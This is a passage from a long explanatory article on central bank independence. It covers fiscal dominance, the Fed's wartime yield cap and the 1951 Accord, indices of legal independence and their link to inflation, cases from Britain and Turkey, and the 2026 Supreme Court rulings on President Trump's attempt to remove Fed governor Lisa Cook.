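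Economists dispute how much this matters in practice. Dotsey (1996), in *Some Not-So-Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*, fitted a model to the American economy and found that the effect was small. Werning (2024), in *Recalculating Sargent and Wallace's "Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic"*, reworked the theory and found a variant that strengthens its conclusions. The outcome depends on whether the government or the central bank gives way. The argument assumes that the government never will, but if the central bank can hold out, the government has to raise taxes, cut spending or default. A law that forbids the central bank to lend to the government helps the bank hold out, but it can't close the budget deficit.

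Kohn said in May 2026 that the United States had not reached fiscal dominance, but noted that President Trump had justified his demands for lower interest rates partly by citing the cost of the government's debt.

### The cap on bond yields

The United States openly practiced fiscal dominance in the 1940s. In April 1942, at the Treasury's request, the Fed committed to holding the interest rate on short-term government debt at 3/8 of 1% and informally capped the rate on long-term bonds at 2.5%. To do so, it had to buy whatever securities other investors would not take at those rates, and it paid with newly created money. Romero notes in *The Treasury-Fed Accord* that Fed chair Marriner Eccles would have preferred higher taxes with wage and price controls, but he and his colleagues put winning the war first.

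The arrangement outlived the war by almost six years. Consumer prices rose by 17.6% in the year to June 1947, but President Harry Truman and his Treasury secretary, John Snyder, still wanted the cap to protect war bonds, which would fall in price if interest rates rose. Hetzel's *From WWII to the Treasury-Fed Accord* reports that when the Philadelphia Reserve Bank urged the Fed's board to abandon the policy in 1947, the board's reply used the phrase "monetary cranks". The Fed complied partly because of Treasury pressure, but also because many economists then expected another depression and thought that monetary policy hardly mattered. By 1950 Snyder would simply announce the terms of a bond sale and assume that the Fed would buy what was left over.

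Inflation during the Korean War forced a decision on whether to keep holding interest rates down. By February 1951 prices were rising at an annual rate of 21%. Truman had summoned the whole rate-setting committee to the White House at the end of January, and his staff then wrongly announced that it had promised to support bond prices. Eccles, then an ordinary member of the board, gave the committee's record of the meeting to the newspapers without consulting his colleagues. The committee told the Treasury that it would stop holding rates down, and on 4 March the two sides announced an agreement, known as the Accord, that separated monetary policy from managing the government's debt.

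The Accord was an ambiguously worded agreement between officials, and the White House soon forced out the Fed's chair, Thomas McCabe. His replacement, William McChesney Martin, had negotiated for the Treasury. Martin turned out to care a great deal about stable prices, so he preserved the Fed's freedom, though Truman might have expected him to surrender it.

Bankers had also pressed the committee to keep the cap. Banks held large amounts of government bonds and stood to lose if bond prices fell. Freeing the Fed from the Treasury therefore also went against the banking industry's immediate wishes.

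### Bankers, regions and Washington

Congress had worried about both groups when it created the Fed. In *Political Foundations of Central Bank Independence*, Richardson lists the fears Americans have had about central banks since the country's founding, including inflation, corruption, political power and the redistribution of wealth. Farmers who borrowed, bankers who lent and politicians who answered to both had reason to fear a central bank that someone else controlled.

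The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 divided power over the central bank between bankers and the government. Carter Glass, a Virginia congressman, originally planned to give most of the authority to bankers. Federal Reserve History's *Federal Reserve Act Signed into Law* explains that President Woodrow Wilson thought neither Congress nor the public would accept this, so he added a board in Washington made up entirely of presidential appointees. Bankers got an advisory council, and commercial banks owned the regional Reserve Banks, each meant to serve its own part of the country. The Treasury secretary sat on the Washington board until a 1935 reform removed him. That reform also moved power over monetary policy towards Washington. This made the president's influence a greater concern, so Congress gave the governors long fixed terms and protection from dismissal without cause.

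Commercial banks still help choose who sets interest rates. Each Reserve Bank has nine directors. Its member banks elect three to represent the banks and three to represent the public, and the Fed's board in Washington appoints the other three. Until 2010, all nine voted to choose the Reserve Bank's president, who takes part in interest-rate decisions. The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's main response to the 2008 financial crisis, took that vote away from the three who represent banks. Member banks still elect three of the six directors who choose the president, though the Fed's board has to approve the choice.

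Dodd-Frank also ordered an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, published as *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011). Fox Business' *Regional Feds urged to avoid conflicts of interest* reported that many institutions with links to Reserve Bank directors had borrowed from the Fed's emergency programmes during the crisis. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Fed, replied that the auditors had found no special treatment of those firms. According to American Banker's *GAO Fears Conflicts of Interest at Fed*, the auditors had also found no director involved in supervising his or her own firm, but they still saw an appearance of conflict.

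Capture occurs when an overseer's decisions shift towards the interests of those it oversees, and it doesn't require favours to particular firms. Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, has warned of "cognitive capture", in which officials come to see the world as bankers do. An audit for improper loans would not detect this shared outlook. In 2008 the chairman of the New York Reserve Bank's board held a seat meant for the public while also serving on the board of Goldman Sachs, an investment bank. Summers called this indefensible, but also pointed out that the Fed needs expertise that is hard to acquire without being close to the industry.

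Officials' own investments are easier to police. In September 2021 it emerged that Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Reserve Bank, had made trades worth more than $1 million each in individual companies' shares during 2020, when the Fed was supporting financial markets. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Reserve Bank had traded in property funds. Both left within weeks. The Fed then barred its senior officials from buying individual shares, holding individual bonds or trading derivatives. For most other trades they must give 45 days' notice, get approval and hold the investment for at least a year, and they may not trade when markets are under heavy stress. An official can't easily profit from a particular decision under these rules, but the rules don't address where the official worked before or hopes to work next.

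### Independence from whom

Richardson defines the Fed's independence as freedom from the president, other politicians, personal interests, banks and businesses, so that it can pursue the public interest as Congress defines it. A central bank can have one of these freedoms without the others, and a reform that increases one may reduce another. Senator Bernie Sanders objected to bankers serving on Reserve Bank boards, comparing them to an oil company's chief running the Environmental Protection Agency. He proposed having the president nominate all the directors and the Senate confirm them, according to *Financial Citizenship*, a book about the legitimacy of central banks. That would reduce the banks' influence, but it would also give the White House some influence over who holds the five votes on interest rates that it doesn't now fill.

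Those votes offer some protection against a president. Much of the hesitation over Burns's easy money in December 1971 came from the Reserve Banks. Alfred Hayes, who ran the New York bank, argued for great caution, and most of the twelve had not yet followed Burns's cut in the discount rate. The Reserve Banks did not stop Burns, but they were harder for Nixon to threaten than a board whose seats he filled. The arrangement that lets banks influence the Fed also makes some of its decision makers more independent of the president. If the politicians were removed and no other check on the industry replaced them, the banks would be the best-organised group with an interest in the result.

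### Whether independence favours creditors

Some critics think central bank independence has always served lenders. Unexpected inflation helps borrowers at lenders' expense, while high interest rates put people out of work. On this view, Rogoff's conservative central banker has a creditor's preferences. Adam Posen, an economist and former member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, said in a lecture quoted in *Financial Citizenship* that independence sounds like "a right wing coup" and in many ways was one.

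Economists reply, in Posen's summary, that independence makes society more patient and leaves everyone better off. Their argument depends on the difference between expected and unexpected inflation. A lender who wants a real return of 3% charges 5% when expecting inflation of 2%, and 9% when expecting 6%. Once people expect the higher inflation, borrowers gain nothing from it and it creates no extra jobs. If political control leads to higher inflation that people expect, ending that control takes nothing from borrowers or workers.

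This reply works well for an economy that has settled down, but less well for the transition. Inflation came down in the early 1980s through recessions that kept American unemployment above 10% for ten months. The fall in inflation also benefited people who had lent at the high fixed rates of 1980, at the expense of those who had borrowed at them.

Some evidence also suggests that independent central banks treat left-wing and right-wing governments differently. The Niskanen Center's *Does the Biden economy have bad election timing or an unfair fed?* reports a finding by the political scientist William Clark that before an election the Fed tends to raise rates if the president is a Democrat and cut them if the president is a Republican. Cahan, Doerr and Potrafke find that in the 1990s very independent central banks raised rates when left-wing governments were in office. A central bank might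 do that without political bias if those governments spent more and pushed up inflation. Clark's pattern is harder to explain this way because it follows the election calendar, but it conflicts with Nordhaus's finding that changes in the discount rate favoured neither party.

After 2008, critics made nearly the opposite complaint, that the Fed's near-zero interest rates and bond purchases widened inequality of wealth. Cheap money does tend to raise the price of the shares and houses that richer people own. So it does not always benefit borrowers at creditors' expense, and a central bank can be accused of serving the rich whether it raises or lowers rates. If the public thinks the bank cares too much about inflation, elected politicians can openly change its mandate and still leave it to set rates. This is easier in Britain, where the government sets the inflation target, than in the United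 States, where Congress has left the Fed to balance jobs against prices.

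## Evidence on independence and inflation

If the theory is right, countries where politicians don't set interest rates should have lower inflation. Economists have tested this for more than thirty years. Their first difficulty was measuring independence.

### Scoring a central bank

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, built an index that many later researchers adapted. They read the central bank laws of up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 and answered 16 questions about each, scoring every answer from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). Questions about lending to the government make up half the weight, those about the governor 20%, and those about the bank's objectives and about who makes policy 15% each.

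On the question about dismissal, a law scores 0 if it lets the government dismiss the governor unconditionally, 0.83 if it rules out dismissal over policy, and 1 if it has no provision for dismissal. This is one of four questions about the governor, each with a weight of 0.05, so moving from the first kind of law to the second raises a country's total by about 0.04. Banning direct loans to the government where there was previously no limit raises it by 0.15.

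*Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli 2024) expands the list to 42 questions and covers 155 countries from 1923 to 2023. The new questions cover the rest of the board, the bank's finances and its public reporting. Romelli gives six groups of questions equal weight, and dismissal of the governor is one of 14 questions in its group, so the same change in the law would add only about 0.01. The average score rose from 0.46 in the 1980s to 0.67 in 2018–23. Romelli counts 370 reforms, of which 279 raised a country's score and 91 lowered it.

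Some of these changes have little to do with politicians. A central bank loses points for supervising commercial banks, so some scores fell after 2008. New Zealand lowered its score on Romelli's scale when it added employment to its central bank's goals in 2018, and raised it again when it removed that goal in 2023, though neither change gave a minister a vote on interest rates. Cukierman and colleagues accepted that their question about objectives measures how conservative a bank's mandate is, in Rogoff's sense, and not its general independence from government. Eijffinger and de Haan, in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, find that indices based on Cukierman's still give some central banks strikingly different scores.

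### When the law is a poor guide

In the 1980s Argentina's central bank scored higher on legal independence than the Bank of England. The Argentine governor's legal term was four years, but governors customarily offered to resign whenever there was a new government or even just a new finance minister, and between 1950 and 1989 they lasted about 13 months on average.

Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country changed its central bank governor. If that happens more than once every four or five years, governors typically hold office for less time than the government and have little reason to plan beyond the next election. The count is less useful where turnover is low, because a governor may keep the job for a long time by being compliant, as they suspected was the case in Britain.

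Their figures for the 1980s show how far the two measures can diverge. The inflation rates here are ordinary percentages, converted from the logarithms they used.

| | Legal score | Changes of governor per year | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.1 | 3% |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.4 | 51% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.0 | 318% |
| United Kingdom | 0.27 | 0.1 | 7% |
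| Japan | 0.18 | 0.3 | 3% |

Across all the countries from 1950 to 1989, the rank correlation between legal score and turnover was 0.000. Japan is a difficult case for both measures. Cukierman and colleagues attribute its low inflation to a finance ministry that was unusually hostile to inflation and strongly influenced the central bank.

### Rich countries and poor ones

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared central bank independence with average inflation from 1955 to 1988 in 16 rich countries. West Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and inflation of about 3%, while Spain and New Zealand had the least independent and inflation of about 8%. Inflation was also steadier where central banks were more independent. The paper's chart of independence against average inflation went into textbooks, including Macmillan's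 *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*.

Alesina and Summers found little evidence that political control of central banks affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Independence therefore seemed to lower inflation without job losses. But a correlation across 16 data points can't establish causation, and an average over three decades can hide the recessions that brought inflation down.

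Cukierman and colleagues found the same link between law and inflation in their 21 industrial countries. Their estimate implies that moving from Britain's legal score to West Germany's would lower a country's inflation from 7% to a little over 4%. In developing countries, inflation had no measurable link to the legal score, but it was higher where central bank governors changed more often. Replacing the governor every two years instead of every five was associated with inflation of, say, 33% instead of 20%.

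In the industrial countries, limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole result. The questions about the governor, the objectives and who makes policy added nothing significant. The Congressional Research Service saw a similar pattern in early studies but thought it had little relevance for Congress, since the Fed cannot finance the government directly.

In the four decades of data, high turnover in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, but high inflation also predicted higher turnover. Cukierman and colleagues concluded that the two form a vicious circle, in which inflation weakens the central bank and a weak central bank allows more inflation.

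### Following countries through reform

Later studies compare the same country before and after it changes its law. In *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque did this for 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. They measured excess money growth, which is the growth of the money supply minus the growth of real output, and how close inflation came to the central bank's target. They call the second measure credibility, but it reflects what the bank achieved, which may differ from what the public believed.

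Governments choose when to reform, and the reason for a reform may also affect inflation. Jung and colleagues tried to address this by using the independence of a region's leading central banks to help predict reform in each country, since governments tend to follow others in their region. They then estimated the effect of only the predicted part of each reform. More independence lowered excess money growth and brought inflation closer to target, and most of the effect came after eight to ten years.

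A separate test compared countries that made large reforms with countries that had a similar history of money growth but did not reform. Large reforms lowered excess money growth by about 2 to 3 percentage points after ten years. The paper's other headline estimate, that a "one-percentage increase" in the index reduces excess money growth by 21%, is far too big to fit this result. It would fit if the 21 referred to a move across the whole scale, from 0 to 1.

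The effects were significant in democracies but not in autocracies, and larger where public debt exceeded 90% of national income. They were weak or absent in countries with inflation targets.

*Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) studied inflation itself and also found a much larger effect in the long run than in the short run. Unlike most earlier research, it found that the long-run effect was larger in developing countries. The two papers share an author and a statistical method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated studies.

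A government that gives up legal control of its central bank may try to regain control through appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues, in *Independent Central Banks*, used biographies, press coverage and expert opinion to judge why governments chose particular governors. Appointments became more political over the period they studied, especially after major reforms meant to protect central banks from politicians. Political appointments were also associated with worse inflation. If this is right, the rise in scores for legal independence overstates how much independence central banks have gained.

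### Presidents' contacts with the Fed

Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, measured political pressure rather than legal independence. He searched the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials, 92% of them with the chair. They lasted 53 minutes on average.

A president may call the Fed for advice, particularly in a recession, so the number of contacts alone doesn't measure political pressure. Drechsel used Nixon's campaign for easier money in late 1971 to separate pressure from requests for advice. In his statistical model, he assumes that a burst of political pressure raises the number of contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices, and that pressure was the main cause of the jump in contacts in late 1971. He then uses the model to find similar bursts in other years and estimate what followed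 them.

Drechsel estimates that ten extra contacts between the president and the Fed in one quarter lowered interest rates by one percentage point at first and left prices about 4% higher after several years. Nixon met Burns 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971. Half that much pressure for six months would mean 17 extra contacts and, in Drechsel's best-known estimate, a price level about 7% higher after a decade. He found little sign of any gain in output and no effect on unemployment.

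Drechsel assumed that prices rise at first, so the evidence is the size and persistence of the rise. The absence of a boom is more informative, because he did not assume it. The results were similar when he added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s. When he left out the contacts and looked for any inflationary shock in 1971, the rise in prices was short-lived, which makes it less likely that his main result reflects that year's other upheavals. Still, the method depends on reading one or two episodes correctly, and Drechsel reports high uncertainty about when pressure occurred outside the 1960s and 1970s.

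Pressure that the public can see may work differently from an ordinary rate cut. Drechsel found that it affected expected inflation much more strongly than a rate cut did, though with a long delay. *Central bank independence*, an April 2026 speech by the Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, describes research by two of the bank's economists on President Trump's attacks on the Fed since 2025. When pressure rose, interest rates on government bonds fell, but so did share prices and the dollar, while gold rose. Financial market measures of expected inflation did not rise. Investors seem to have worried more about American institutions in general than about inflation, at least at first.

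### Britain in 1997 and Turkey after 2019

The British government sells both ordinary bonds and bonds whose payments rise with prices. If an ordinary bond yields 7% and an indexed one yields 3% plus inflation, they pay the same when inflation is about 4%. The gap between the two yields is therefore a rough measure of expected inflation. In early 1997 the gap for long-term bonds implied inflation of around 4%, although the government was aiming for 2.5%.

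On 6 May 1997, five days after an election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. The announcement surprised almost everyone, and the expected inflation implied by long-term bonds fell by about half a percentage point soon afterwards. The Bank gained only instrument independence, so ministers still set the inflation target. The theory of inflation bias predicts this fall, since investors had apparently doubted that ministers would meet the target while they also controlled interest rates.

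A slow change in British attitudes is unlikely to explain such a fast fall. But Brown also raised interest rates that day, and investors may have been reacting partly to the new government rather than the new arrangement, since a government willing to give up control of interest rates probably dislikes inflation more than they had thought. The gap between the two kinds of bond also includes extra payment for the risk of inflation, so it may have fallen partly because investors saw less of that risk.

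Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who holds that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed the central bank's governor in July 2019 and the next one in November 2020. The third, Naci Ağbal, raised the bank's main rate to 19% in March 2021, and Erdoğan dismissed him two days later. Under Ağbal's successor, the bank cut the rate to 14% between September and December, although inflation was rising. The lira lost more than 40% of its value against the dollar that year. Official inflation rose from about 16% when Ağbal left to more than 85% in October 2022. After the 2023 election, Erdoğan appointed new officials, who raised the rate from 8.5% to 50% in under a year.

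Higher world energy prices explain some of Turkey's inflation, but inflation was far below 85% in other countries that imported the same oil and gas. The fall of the lira made imports more expensive, and the rate cuts were a major cause of that fall. Inflation did drop for a few months after the first dismissal, but Turkey is still the clearest recent case of a politician taking control of interest rates, forcing them down and getting much higher inflation. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a country with moderate inflation passes a better law.

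### Whether a dislike of inflation causes both

Posen argued in the mid-1990s that countries do not adopt independent central banks at random. Financial firms usually oppose inflation, and where they are powerful, they may press for an independent central bank and support it when it raises interest rates. Low inflation would then come from that support, so a country that copied the law without having the support would gain little. Japan in the 1980s fits this view, since its officials hated inflation but its central bank had little legal independence.

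Studies that follow the same country over time partly answer Posen's objection. If Germans have always disliked inflation more than Italians, that difference cannot explain why inflation changes after a reform in either country. Nagel cites Agur's finding that reforms in advanced economies came before falls in inflation, not after them. Nagel reads the literature as showing that the effect often shrinks once researchers allow for other causes, but remains statistically and economically significant.

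Nagel runs a central bank and has an interest in that conclusion, but he cites less favourable results in his footnotes. Klomp and de Haan examined more than 100 countries and found a significant effect in only a minority of them. Kokoszczyński and Mackiewicz-Łyziak found a significant relationship only in developing countries, while Lim found one only in advanced countries. Nobody knows the size of the effect well, because the group of countries in which it appears changes with the method researchers use.

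Studies that follow countries over time do not account for changes in public attitudes. Jung and colleagues note that reforms often followed high inflation. A public that has just lived through it may want a new central bank law, but it may also accept higher interest rates and smaller budget deficits. Unusually high inflation also tends to fall with or without a new law. Comparing countries that reformed with others that had similar money growth helps account for this tendency, but does not help much with changing attitudes.

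### The worldwide fall in inflation

Inflation fell in most of the world during the 1990s, while most countries were making their central banks more independent. Almost anything else that spread in that decade would also correlate with lower inflation. Jung and colleagues account for the global part of this trend by comparing each country with others in the same year. If cheap imports lowered inflation everywhere by the same amount, that drop would not affect their estimates of the effect of independence.

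Regional trends are harder to remove. Predicting a country's reform from its neighbours' reforms works only if nothing else the countries share affects its inflation. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, encouraged many of them to make their central banks independent. It usually asked for smaller budget deficits too, which can lower inflation without any change to the central bank. If several countries in a region made both changes at about the same time, some of the effect that Jung and colleagues attribute to independence is due to the smaller deficits.

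Their results also depend heavily on the period, with the link between independence and either outcome coming mainly from reforms before 2001. One explanation is that later reforms could add little, since many countries had already adopted independence and inflation was already low. Another is that the method did not fully remove the general fall in inflation from the estimates for the earlier reforms. The weak results for countries with inflation targets are ambiguous in the same way, because a public target may achieve some of what a legal guarantee of independence achieves elsewhere.

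### Inflation from 2021 to 2023

Independent central banks then presided over the highest inflation that rich countries had seen in about four decades. In 2022 it peaked at 9.1% in the United States, 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in Britain. The Fed did not start raising interest rates until March of that year, when inflation was already close to 8%, and the ECB waited until July.

This shows that independence does not prevent inflation, but the differences between countries had little to do with who controlled interest rates. Estonia and France share the ECB, yet inflation reached about 25% in Estonia and about 7% in France. Energy prices, which rose much more in some countries than in others, explain more of that gap than central bank law could. Central banks were slow to raise rates, apparently because they wrongly forecast that inflation would soon pass. Elected politicians might have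 made the same mistake. Few of them were demanding higher rates in 2021, and some objected when rates rose. Romelli notes that Sanna Marin, then Finland's prime minister, shared a complaint about central banks that protect their credibility "by driving economies into recession".

Inflation then fell to around 3% in both the United States and the euro area by late 2023, and American unemployment stayed below 4% throughout that year. Defenders of independence can say this is what should happen when people trust the central bank. But energy prices also fell and supply problems eased, which would have lowered inflation under almost any kind of central bank. The episode doesn't settle much about the value of independence, though it does show that a reputation for independence did not make central banks act quickly.

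The causal evidence is strongest for actual political control of central banks. Turkey's experience, the American evidence on presidential pressure and the record of frequent dismissals in developing countries all suggest that politicians who force interest rates down can cause lasting inflation. Legal reform is also fairly likely to lower inflation over about a decade in a democracy where inflation is high and the government respects the law. There is much less reason to think that a country with low inflation and an inflation target would lower inflation further by raising its legal independence score a few points.

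## Legal protections for central banks and how they have held

A politician who wants lower interest rates can try to change a central bank's goals, finances or officials, or can pressure the governor directly. Each of the usual legal protections blocks one of these methods, and a determined government tends to switch to one that is still available.

### Goals and money

A short, published list of goals gives a central bank a legal reason to refuse requests. If a minister wants cheap loans for farmers, the governor can answer that the law gives the bank no such task. At a Cleveland Fed panel in May 2026, the economist Ricardo Reis said independence suits monetary policy because the bank has a clear target, inflation, and a tool that can achieve it. He thought the case was less well established for financial stability, which is often also a central bank's job.

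A broad mandate protects a central bank less than a narrow one. "Moderate long-term interest rates" is one of the Fed's legal goals, so a president who wants the government to borrow more cheaply can cite the statute. Central banks also stretch their own mandates. Athanasios Orphanides, another member of the panel, said that the Fed had put too much weight on employment in the 1970s and again recently, both times at the expense of stable prices. Kohn, a former vice chair of the Fed, thinks the strategy it adopted in 2020 delayed its response to inflation in 2021. The Fed had justified that strategy partly by pointing to the job prospects of disadvantaged groups, which Kohn thinks a single policy instrument is poorly suited to address. When a central bank adds its own goals, it also becomes harder for it to refuse those that politicians suggest.

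Control of its own budget protects a central bank from a legislature that might cut its funds to punish a rate rise. When the Fed's interest costs began to exceed its income in late 2022, it recorded the shortfall against future profits and did not have to ask Congress for money. But an institution that approves its own spending is easily accused of waste. The Trump administration later attacked the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, mainly over a $2.4 billion renovation of the Fed's headquarters.

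A ban on lending to the government stops the treasury from covering a deficit by having the central bank credit its account. Both the EU treaty and American law forbid the central bank to buy new bonds from the government, but allow it to buy the same bonds from investors. A dealer can therefore buy a bond from the treasury and sell it to the central bank days later. By mid-2022 the Fed held more than $5.7 trillion of government debt bought in the market. The ban still matters because the treasury can't make the central bank buy. The EU's Court of Justice has tried to preserve the difference between buying from the government and buying from investors by allowing the ECB to buy government bonds only if investors can't be certain that it will. In the 1940s investors could be certain that the Fed would buy, because it had promised to hold down the government's borrowing costs.

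### Seats and votes

Long, staggered terms limit how many decision makers one president can choose. A Fed governor's full term is 14 years, and one of the seven terms ends every second January. A president who serves four years can expect to fill two seats. One who serves eight consecutive years can expect to fill four, a majority of the board, but the fourth opens only in the last year.

This arithmetic holds only if governors serve their full terms, and most leave early. Each early departure gives the president an extra seat to fill. Lisa Cook, for example, joined the board in 2022 to finish the last two years of Janet Yellen's term. By September 2025 Donald Trump had appointed three of the seven governors, two of them in his first term. The third, Stephen Miran, filled a vacancy left by a governor who had resigned months before her term ended. One more seat would have given Trump's appointees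 a majority.

The chair's term is four years, much shorter than a governor's, so nearly every president gets to choose someone for the most influential post. The effect of that choice is limited because changing the interest rate takes seven of the committee's twelve votes, and the chair has only one. Miran, who had taken leave from a White House job to join the board, wanted a cut of half a percentage point at his first meeting, but the other eleven voters chose a cut of a quarter point.

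A committee can still follow its chair, as the unanimous vote for easier money under Burns in 1971 showed. A majority of the board also has some power over the other voters, who are Reserve Bank presidents, because the board must approve their reappointment. All twelve presidents serve five-year terms that end at the same time, most recently in February 2026. If Trump had replaced Cook quickly, four governors of his choosing, voting together, could have refused to reappoint presidents who opposed lower rates. In December 2025 the board reappointed eleven of the twelve, and the other was retiring.

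The regional banks have also protected the Fed against its own mistakes. Michael Bordo, an economic historian on the Cleveland Fed's panel, described how the St. Louis bank argued in the 1960s and 1970s that the Fed should pay more attention to the money supply, against the prevailing view in Washington. Researchers at the Minneapolis bank worked with outside economists on time inconsistency. Bordo thinks such ideas are less likely to take hold in central banks with a single hierarchy.

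### Minutes and testimony

The Fed publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting and full transcripts after five years, and its chair testifies to Congress. A member who votes for low interest rates to please a president therefore has to give an economic argument that others can examine, which makes it harder to yield to pressure. But the minutes cover only what officials say to one another, so they don't reveal what a president tells the chair on the telephone. The public learned what Nixon had said to Burns only because Nixon recorded his own conversations.

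Governments can also use officials' testimony against them. In 2026, the Justice Department criminally investigated Powell over what he had told a Senate committee about the renovation of the Fed's headquarters.

### New Zealand's contract and Australia's override

New Zealand's 1989 law made the governor alone responsible for monetary policy. The finance minister and the governor had to sign and publish an agreement that set an inflation target. The first, in March 1990, called for inflation between 0% and 2% by the end of 1992. The government could dismiss the governor for failing to meet the agreement, which could include missing the target. The Federal Reserve Act has no comparable test because it sets no numerical target.

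The law also let ministers order the bank to pursue a different economic aim for up to a year, but they had to publish the order and put it before parliament. No government used this power. After an election in late 1990, the new government and the governor, Don Brash, signed a new agreement that moved the deadline to the end of 1993. In 1996 another agreement widened the target to between 0% and 3%. New Zealand's politicians loosened the bank's instructions in public and left the interest rate to Brash.

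The threat of dismissal turned out to be weaker than the contract suggested. Inflation rose above the 2% ceiling in the mid-1990s, but the outside directors who monitored Brash did not recommend dismissal, and he kept his job. A government that dismissed its governor every time the bank missed the inflation target would lose good governors to bad luck, but never dismissing one for a miss weakens the contract.

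Australia's government has had a legal power to override its central bank since the early 1950s. If the treasurer and the bank's board disagree about policy, they must first try to reach agreement. If they fail, the board gives the treasurer a written statement of its views. The treasurer may then ask the governor-general, who acts on the government's advice, to issue an order that determines the policy, and the government takes responsibility for it. Within 15 sitting days, the treasurer must put the order, the government's reasons and the board's statement before parliament, so the public can read the bank's objections.

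No Australian treasurer has used the power to override the Reserve Bank of Australia. In 2023 an independent review of the bank recommended that parliament abolish the power, and the government introduced a bill that year to do so. Abolition would have made it clearer that the bank had the final say. Paul Keating and Peter Costello, former treasurers from opposing parties, were among those who argued that an elected government should keep it. The government gave way, and the law parliament passed in 2024 kept the override.

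Keating and Costello had the better argument, because the override gives a determined government an alternative to private threats. Lohmann's theory also suggests that an override with a suitable deterrent against its use makes the central bank more responsive in emergencies. But the Australian procedure deters a government only if it finds a public quarrel embarrassing. Trump has demanded lower rates in public for years, so publicity alone might not have deterred him from using a similar power.

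The United States has no such procedure. A president who wants a different interest rate can ask Congress to change the law, wait for vacancies on the Federal Reserve Board, or try to force a member out.

### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

The Federal Reserve Act lets the president remove a governor before the end of a term "for cause" but does not define the phrase. The requirement is meant to prevent the president from removing governors over policy disagreements. The obvious way to evade it is to find misconduct unrelated to interest rates and cite that as the cause.

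The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts President Trump's attempt to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook in August 2025. On 20 August William Pulte, the director of a federal housing agency, published a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later Trump called on her to resign, and on 25 August he announced that he had fired her. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook denies the charge and says that Trump wants to force the Fed to lower interest rates.

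Cook sued, and on 9 September a trial judge ordered that she stay in office while the case continued. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. It argued that courts could not review the president's decision, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness counted as cause, and that a court could not keep a dismissed governor in office before the lawsuit ended.

The Court rejected all three arguments by five votes to four on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that accepting any of them would in effect let the president dismiss governors at will. The third argument matters because if a governor had to wait for a final judgment, a president could keep her from voting for years even if he eventually lost the case.

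The Court also rejected Cook's definition of cause, which covered only poor performance in office and ineligibility for the post. It called for a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. A court must ask whether the charge implies that the governor is unfit, or whether the president just wants a more agreeable replacement. Roberts reasoned that if any past misstep were enough for removal, every governor would have that in mind when voting. But the Court did not decide whether a false statement made on a mortgage application before taking office would be enough.

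Cook won on procedure. The Court held that a governor with a fixed term must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Trump's social media post offered none of these. The response could be in writing, and the hearing need not resemble a trial. The Court confirmed in a footnote that the president could try again to remove her.

### An exception for one institution

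On the same day, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) reached the opposite result for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had fired its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without alleging misconduct. The FTC's law was more specific than the Fed's, allowing removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court struck down that protection by six votes to three. It reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, enforces some 80 laws and brings lawsuits, and that the constitution gives the president control over those who exercise that power. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent on which independent agencies had relied, and it will affect any future regulator of AI companies.

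*Cook* immediately addressed the question of the Fed's legal protections, which *Slaughter* had left open. Roberts relied on history. The First Bank of the United States, created by Congress in 1791, had directors who answered only to private shareholders, and the president appointed only five of the 25 directors of its successor. In the Court's view, the Fed continues a tradition, as old as the constitution, of keeping monetary policy away from the president.

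The historical argument for the Fed's protection is weaker than the protection itself. The Fed writes and enforces rules for commercial banks, much as the FTC does for other companies. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings and thought the question deserved more than a few paragraphs. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception, for now, to the general rule in *Slaughter*. The majority added in a footnote that it was not approving any new regulatory powers for the Fed that have little to do with monetary policy. A narrow mandate therefore now helps the Fed legally as well as politically, because Congress could weaken the Fed's protection by giving it unrelated work.

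The exception for the Fed is somewhat sturdier than the vote count suggests. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, but of the four dissenters in *Cook*, only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the Fed's protection is unconstitutional. The other three objected mainly to deciding so much at an early stage of the lawsuit. The government had not contested its constitutionality either. Congress could settle what counts as cause by listing the grounds for removal, but it could also abolish the protection.

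### The second attempt

Trump used the opening the footnote had left. In October 2026 he set up a committee to investigate Cook and wrote that she "shall" attend a hearing at the White House in early November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026). The White House called it a "committee of inquiry", a phrase Roberts had quoted from an account of how President William Howard Taft investigated two officials before firing them.

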